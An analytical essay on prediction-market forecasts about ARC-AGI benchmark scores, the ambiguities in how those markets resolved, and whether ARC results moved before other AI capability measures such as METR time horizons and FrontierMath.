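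Only 17 people forecast the winning score and 23 the organisation, on a site where questions usually attract well over 100. Metaculus, which also collects probabilities without betting, had 124 forecasters for *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025). This question was about the best score on the contest's public standings on 31 August. When it closed on 1 August, the median forecast was 24%, with half the probability between 22% and 26.7%.

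The final winning score was 24.03%, but it was measured on different puzzles and two months after the date in the question, so the near-exact match is partly luck. Forecasters could also watch the standings change. Their success shows a crowd can predict a contest a few weeks ahead, which is much easier than predicting it a year ahead.

### Which ARC, which puzzles and at what cost

In December 2024, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% with 202 traders, the most on any of these Manifold markets. One bullish trader, asked why they were so confident, answered, "Vibes based for the most part." The question was about ARC-AGI-1, and its creator promised to keep the bar at 85% on the private puzzles even if ARC Prize changed its requirements. ARC Prize then moved the 2025 contest to ARC-AGI-2. The fixed bar did not protect traders from this change,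 because it left no official contest in which to claim the old prize.

Manifold's question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* allowed commercial models but set a cost limit of roughly $10,000 a run. OpenAI's o3 preview passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but that run used 172 times as much computation as its run within the limit, according to Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024). Manifold therefore resolved the part of the question about 1 January 2025 as NO, so forecasters who had correctly expected AI to reach 85% that year still lost. The question's title also named the public puzzles, while o3's score came from the semi-private ones.

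The title of Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* referred to "the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" without specifying a version. In February 2025, the median forecast from its six forecasters was February 2026. A model had already reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1 with no cost limit. Gemini 3 Deep Think came very close to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, but that benchmark came out after the forecast, so the forecasters deserve no credit for the match. They had also still assigned 8% probability to dates before October 2024, which had already passed.

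The word "model" was also ambiguous in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had a deadline of April 2026. After trading began, the creator ruled that general software such as Claude Code was allowed but that programs built for ARC weren't. This excluded Confluence Labs' 97.9% on the public puzzles, which might otherwise have counted. The answer was NO because no general model passed 90% until GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

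The market probability was about 48% in mid-February and 18% on 24 March. In February, a trading bot on Manifold argued that it should be below 5%. The bot cited a record score of 54% and ARC Prize's statement that closing the efficiency gap required new science. Another trader rightly called this "outdated analysis", since Deep Think had just scored 84.6%. The bot was right about the outcome, but the same reasoning would have produced a badly wrong forecast on a question with a July deadline.

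### Two meanings of "Grand Prize" in 2026

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* has the longest price history of these markets. The last column gives the best score by a general model at the time.

| Date | Probability | Traders | Best general model on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | 45% | 45 | Test not yet released |
| 16 December 2025 | 55% | 70 | 54% |
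| 7 February 2026 | 46% | 75 | 69% |
| 17 June 2026 | 45% | 83 | 89% |

The first and last prices are the same, but they refer to different tests. In February 2025, Manifold's description mentioned 85% on "the benchmark", which then meant ARC-AGI-1. The later description names ARC-AGI-2, so people who had bought YES early ended up with a bet on a much harder test.

The later text also has a fallback. If ARC Prize publishes a new test or alters the threshold, what matters is whether it pays, or commits to pay, "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize". In 2026 ARC Prize gave that label to an award for the best write-up and made 85% the condition for a separate Bonus Prize. There are at least three ways to read the market after that change:

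- **By the score:** YES requires a contest entry with at least 85%.
- **By the label:** YES requires only that ARC Prize pays for the best write-up, even if the best entry scores 30%.
- **By the original prize:** The text refers to a "$1 million Grand Prize". The 2026 award is worth $275,000 and rewards something else, so nobody can claim the original and the answer is NO.

Based on the contest results, YES is the most sensible answer, because four teams passed 85% and most traders thought they were betting on whether any team would. The outcome could still be disputed, because the question's text requires the "winning submission" to reach 85%. The Grand Prize goes to the team with the best write-up, which may not be one of those four.

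The label reading also makes the June price of 45% look strange. Some write-up was bound to be the best. ARC Prize reserves the right to give fewer awards, but it had little reason to withhold this one. Anyone who took the fallback literally should have put the probability well above 90%. Traders either hadn't noticed the new rules or expected the market's creator to insist on the score.

That spring, an automated trader on Manifold put the probability of YES at 12%, citing the 61-point gap between the 2025 winner's score and the target. If the market resolves YES, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.77, compared with 0.30 for the market's 45%.

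### Markets on ARC-AGI-3

Traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* made one of the better forecasts. On 17 June 2026, when the best verified score was 1.5%, the market's 26 traders gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before January 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% at the start of September, in both of ARC Prize's harnesses. The traders did slightly better than a simple extrapolation from the June score at ARC-AGI-2's 2025 pace, which would have put the date in late February 2027. But they also gave a 15% chance that it would happen before 1 July, which would have required the score to rise thirtyfold in two weeks.

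ARC Prize revised its scoring in April, while this market was open. The creator was annoyed because people had already traded based on the old rules, but couldn't calculate scores under those rules without unpublished data from the hidden games. The creator therefore switched the market to the new, more generous scoring.

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* required a model to score "at or above the human baseline, as evaluated by the creators". It stood at 16% on 1 May with 75 traders, who argued about what the baseline was. Under the launch rules, the human baseline was a score of 100%. One trader finished an eight-level game in 469 moves, against a baseline total of 577, but scored 76.6% because they used more moves than the baseline on a couple of levels.

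Astra scored below 100% in both harnesses, which supported NO, but traders holding YES could quote ARC Prize's statement that in action efficiency Astra "matched and surpassed human parity". The 100% that ARC Prize listed for GPT-6.2 in November should settle the dispute in favor of YES, since the question's wording accepts a score equal to the baseline.

On Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, OpenAI led with 32%, ahead of Anthropic with 26% and Google with 23%. The creator worried that a lab could win because an outside developer had built a program around its model, and leaned towards excluding such programs. Whether they were excluded made no difference, because Astra needed no outside program.

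### What the prices measured

The chance of someone winning the contest target can be split into two parts:

P(prize) = P(some AI system can do it) × P(an open, cheap system does it by the deadline, given that some system can)

By 17 June 2026 the first part was close to 1, because Claude Fable 5 had already scored 89.2%. On the score-based reading, the market's 45% was therefore a forecast of whether contestants would catch up by November, not of how capable the best AI will become.

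Between December and June, general models gained 35 points while the Manifold price fell by ten points. Some of this makes sense, since each month without a strong contest entry left less time for one. Thin trading could also explain it. From 7 February to 17 June, the total traded rose only from about 17,000 to 19,000 units of play money, and eight new people joined the market. Deep Think's 84.6% score, published in those months, should have moved the price a good deal.

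Markets on ability alone gave much higher probabilities. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* stood at 98%. It allowed any cost and ran until 2030, so its target was much easier to meet than the prize's. Still, the prize market's 46% would have been a very misleading measure of the public's view of AI progress.

Forecasting questions that don't depend on contest rules can still depend on deadlines. Manifold's *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* required a verified score above 60% before 15 January 2026, which its 11 traders gave a 13% chance. Deep Think's verified score came a few weeks too late, so the answer depended more on a release schedule than on what Google could build.

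The smallest markets can be misleading. Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* had six traders. On a version with a 2030 deadline, a trader admitted to "making bad trades on illiquid markets" to confuse players of a guessing game.

Even a large, careful crowd's benchmark forecasts would provide less independent evidence about timelines than they seem to. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied a survey of forecasts for 2025 benchmarks and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. Their benchmark forecasts may partly restate their existing timelines, so someone who shortens their own timeline because of those forecasts may be counting the same opinion twice.

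### A question that would say more about timelines

A better question would leave out prizes and open-source rules, which is easy. AI models' practice on the puzzle format is harder to deal with, because it could make even a well-worded question about ARC-AGI-2 resolve YES without much progress in the models' ability to learn new things.

The question should therefore be about a test that doesn't exist yet, and count only models whose training ended before anyone outside ARC Prize saw the test's format. No general model would have passed such a test at either of the last two launches, when the best scores were far below the average person's.

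The comparison should be with the average tester, not with a panel. Scoring rules should stay as they were at launch. Cost is worth asking about separately, so forecasters could give one probability for the question below and another with the added condition that the run costs no more per task than ARC Prize paid its testers. The wording could be:

> Before 1 January 2029, will ARC Prize publish a result in which an AI model scores at least as high as the average first-time human tester on the next version of ARC-AGI? The next version is the first new one released after this question opens, and only scores on its semi-private tasks count. The developer must have finished training the model before ARC Prize showed the new format to anyone outside the foundation. ARC Prize must run the test itself, using only software that the developer offers to all its customers and did not build for ARC.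 The scoring rules published at launch apply to both the model and the testers, even if ARC Prize changes them later. The question is void if ARC Prize releases no new version by 1 January 2028 or publishes no average for its testers.

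## Whether ARC scores moved before other measures of capability

Of the three ARC tests, ARC-AGI-1 most plausibly gave early warning. The jump in its scores in December 2024 was among the first public signs of what reasoning models could do. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose at about the same time as other measures of AI ability, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose after most of them. Several prominent forecasters who shortened their timelines in autumn 2026 relied mainly on evidence other than ARC scores.

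### What ARC Prize claims

ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC scores have predictive power. From 2019 to 2024, companies improved their models mainly by training them with more data and computation. Scores rose on most tests but hardly moved on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted by Willison, says ARC-AGI-1 scores went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 76%, and ARC Prize says no other benchmark at the time precisely identified the arrival of AI reasoning.

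Scores on other benchmarks had also risen, so "no other" is too strong. Three months before the o3 result, OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, and reported large gains in competition mathematics. On the day of the o3 result, it also reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. But the jump on ARC-AGI-1 was much easier to interpret, because scores there had been nearly flat for years, while FrontierMath was only about six weeks old.

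Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also supports ARC Prize on this point. It reports that the best score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speed-up predates o3, but Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, so anyone who took the o3 result seriously had warning a year earlier.

The claim for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. ARC Prize says progress on it "precisely corroborated" the reasoning skill that made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful, but scores can corroborate a development that people have already noticed. Anthropic first offered Claude Code in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 came out, and the best general models still scored about 3% that spring. ARC-AGI-2 scores therefore can't have risen before coding agents arrived, though they could have risen before the agents' rapid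 improvement later in the year.

In its review of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called the grid puzzles a "scientific canary" for AI reasoning. The review also mentions that AI systems earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the ICPC, a university programming contest. Those results came in July and September, when the best general model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 16%. Some of those systems were experimental and might have done better on ARC than the models on sale. But in public results, progress appeared in mathematics and programming before it appeared in ARC scores.

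### The dates side by side

The table below sets the ARC scores beside three other measures:

- **METR's time horizon:** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need.
- **The Epoch Capabilities Index:** Epoch combines more than 50 benchmarks into one number, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).
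- **FrontierMath Tier 4:** This is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with problems at research level.

The ARC columns give the best verified score by a general model up to that date.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | METR time horizon | Epoch index | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3.0% | – | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | 16.0% | – | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 150 (GPT-5) | about 5% |
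| November 2025 | 37.6% | – | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | – | – |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | – | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | – | – |
| March 2026 | 84.6% | 0.5% | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | – | – |
| June 2026 | 89.2% | 1.5% | – | – | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 30.2% | – | – | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | – | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

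The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later tracker. METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering recent values by up to 20%, so the 2025 figures may be slightly high. The index values come from Epoch, although Pixel Magazine gives Astra 169. The 2026 mathematics scores come from OpenAI, and the 5% figure comes from QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet.

ARC-AGI-2 scores and METR's time horizon rose together. Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 37.6%, and its time horizon was roughly twice as long.

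However, METR's time horizons were more useful for forecasting a year ahead. They had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from one hour in February 2025 would have given a forecast of 12 hours in early 2027, about a year later than it happened. That forecast was poor, but the ARC-AGI-2 scores available in May 2025 supported only a forecast of no improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 scores lagged behind METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. In March 2026, Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, while the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.5%, on games that people finish in minutes. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't be compared with the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores that summer. ARC-AGI-3 was still useful in those months because it separated the leading models after METR's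 tasks had become too easy for them.

Epoch finds that its index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. ARC-AGI-2 scores surged between November 2025 and February 2026 with no obvious change in that trend before or after. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to 62.7% in 2026, while the index kept rising at roughly its usual pace. The ARC surges therefore look more like models passing the middle of each test's difficulty range than early signs of a general acceleration.

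ARC-AGI-2 scores may have risen before FrontierMath Tier 4 scores. ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% in February 2026, four months before the first comparable Tier 4 score in the table. But this series has no Tier 4 scores between July 2025 and June 2026, so the lead could be anywhere from zero to four months. Epoch also replaced the problem set in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores may have been too low. ARC-AGI-3 scores clearly rose later than Tier 4 scores, since they were at 1.5% when Tier 4 was already at 87.8%.

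These verdicts are tentative. A new model usually moves every measure on the day of its release, and releases come weeks or months apart, so a short lead may only reflect which model someone tested first. ARC scores have also risen sharply only three times, in late 2024, late 2025 and mid-2026, which is too few to show that ARC usually leads, even if all three cases pointed the same way.

The tests' design also makes them likely to lag other measures of capability. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Scores on a test made of such tasks start near zero even when models are strong at other work, and they can rise only once developers fix the weakness the test was built around.

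### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

ARC scores and other evidence of capability disagreed most over GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, doing far worse than an untrained person at simple games. Yet The Algorithmic Bridge wrote at the time that such models could now easily refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also repeated OpenAI's claim that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, Luna, meaning that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training by itself.

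One explanation is that Sol really was bad at learning new things. ARC Prize had described such a weakness three months earlier in *ARC-AGI-3*. It argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, because models have read a huge literature and software can check proofs. A new game has no literature, and the player isn't told what counts as winning.

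But this doesn't fit ARC Prize's account of how Sol lost. According to the notes quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, Sol almost always identified the basic mechanics of a game. In the game LP85, for example, it worked out that it had to park a tile on one track while it moved another. It failed later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan, which is a strange weakness in a model that can follow a long mathematical argument to the end.

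The other explanation is that the Standard harness understated Sol's ability by discarding its reasoning after every move. When Sol works on a proof, it can build on its earlier reasoning. With better memory, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and in some outside programs the score passed 95%.

Better memory doesn't fully explain the gap between Sol and Astra. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score roughly 30% on the hidden games with the new settings, while Astra scored above 96% with similar settings at every effort level. So Sol had a real weakness, probably in organising what it had learned over a long game. Outside programs could largely make up for this weakness on the public games, and OpenAI's next flagship model hardly had it.

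The comparison with mathematics is also uneven, because an ARC-AGI-3 score is an average over 55 games, while a solved Erdős problem is a success selected from all the problems the model tried. Sol's average over all the open problems mathematicians have given it might be low too.

Within two months, the 7.8% score no longer supported the conclusion that general learning was many years away. The Algorithmic Bridge more reasonably concluded that a score of 50% now depended more on better software around the model than on greater intelligence. It also noted that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued.

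### Whether ARC adds to a general measure

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single number for general ability predicted every score, ARC results would tell forecasters nothing that the Epoch index didn't. One way to check is to fit an equation to a set of models:

performance on other work = a + b × general index + c × ARC score + error

If c is close to zero, ARC adds little or nothing beyond the index. The equation has to include the index because newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across several years of models. There isn't yet enough ARC-AGI-3 data for this calculation. Only three of the ten models in the Standard-harness series scored above 2.5%, and an equation with three adjustable numbers will fit three points perfectly whether or not ARC adds information.

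Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such extra dimensions in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He found that general capability was the dominant dimension, and that a second dimension separated models that were good at agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps, but weaker at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on this second dimension.

The scores in OpenAI's launch table for Astra suggest that a similar divide separates the two ARC tests. The clearest comparison is between Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out two weeks apart.

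| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 73.2% |
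| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 94.6% | 93.7% |

Opus 5 also led on all five coding tests and both computer-use tests for which OpenAI lists scores for both models. A forecaster interested in AI agents would therefore have ranked the two correctly using ARC-AGI-3, but wrongly using ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath.

The divide has exceptions, since Sol led on three security tests that also require many steps. Several of the coding margins are only a few points, while the ARC-AGI-3 scores differ fourfold. Two models are also too few to establish a pattern. Still, the divide is a reason to think ARC-AGI-3 measures something that mathematics tests miss.

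General indices also differ on how far Astra is ahead of Sol. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores only 0.3 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index, while Epoch ranks it well ahead of every other model. If Epoch's index includes ARC, comparing ARC scores with it is slightly circular, but one benchmark among more than 50 can't account for much of the index's rise.

### How forecasters reacted

Chollet moved his forecast for AGI closer after Astra's result. Pixel Magazine reports that he found progress "twice as fast" as he had expected. In February 2026 he had predicted on X that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated in about a year, and Astra came close to saturating it about six months after the test's launch.

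Two of his earlier statements support different readings of this speed. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports him saying around the launch that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He committed himself to this view before the scores rose, which counts in his favour. But in his February post he also warned that scores would go up fast if large AI companies targeted the test directly. By that reasoning, a quick rise could partly reflect how hard companies had worked on this kind of game.

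ARC Prize was more cautious than its co-founder's new forecast might suggest. In its report on Astra, it called the model a "step-function change", nearly the phrase Chollet used for o3 in 2024, but repeated its earlier position that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The research firm Forrester had forecast that a first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that this stage had begun and cited ARC-AGI-3's move from "unsolvable to solved in six months". However, Forrester's first stage only requires a system to work within a specific field under close supervision. ARC Prize uses AGI to mean a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, so the two organisations could agree about everything Astra can do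 and still disagree about whether it's AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, was unusually positive about Astra. According to a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it a genuine advance by multiple accounts. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. ARC Prize had found Astra doing something like this. In one game, it invented a shorthand for its plans, with entries such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2". Marcus still disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

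The largest changes in published timelines that autumn had other causes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group's Eli Lifland moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

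Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also moved his forecast for AI that can improve itself from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) says he relied on mathematical results that looked creative and on TasteVal, a test of judgment in AI research. TasteVal gives models eight tasks from AI development and compares their performance with that of 24 human experts. The best model beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

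These forecasters had good reason to prefer such evidence, because their timelines depend heavily on how soon AI can speed up AI research, and METR and TasteVal are meant to measure that directly. A forecaster who relies on ARC scores has to assume that skill at learning games carries over to research.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and successful forecasters in April and May 2026, before the surge in ARC-AGI-3 scores, when the best verified score was 0.5%. The experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

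### Closed games and open-ended work

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who presses a key and sees a block rotate has learned a reliable rule from one try. A biologist who sees a drug work once may need dozens of repeats to be sure the result wasn't chance. Each game also has a fixed goal and signals when a level is complete, whereas a manager deciding which product to develop may not know for years whether the choice was right, and colleagues may disagree about what would count as success.

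ARC Prize accepts this objection. Its Astra report says the test's closed, predictable games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, twice the previous record. OpenAI also says the settings behind the 99.9% score weren't designed for the test.

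A better way to assess the objection is to see how much Astra improved on other work. Between Sol and Astra, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold in the Standard harness. OpenAI's table shows very uneven gains elsewhere:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
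| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

So the model that was much better at learning games was also much better at some practical work, although the table can't show that the same skill was responsible. The gains on design and biology were small. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no Astra result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, so it is unclear whether Astra meets the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

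More broadly, ARC Prize replies that no single version of the test was supposed to settle whether AGI has arrived. Chollet's criterion, quoted in the 2025 review, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, saturation of an old test matters less than how badly models do on a new one. Models scored below 5% at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, which showed that ARC Prize could still create such tasks. If models matched people on a new test on the day it launched, that would be much stronger evidence of AGI than Astra's 99.9%, provided that ARC Prize had tried hard to make the test difficult.

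For its next test, ARC Prize is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Success on these would be more relevant to forecasts of transformative AI than success at games. But few people could improve an AI model after a 90-minute session, so such a test would probably have to compare AI with specialists. It would then lack the simple comparison with untrained people that has made ARC scores easy to understand.
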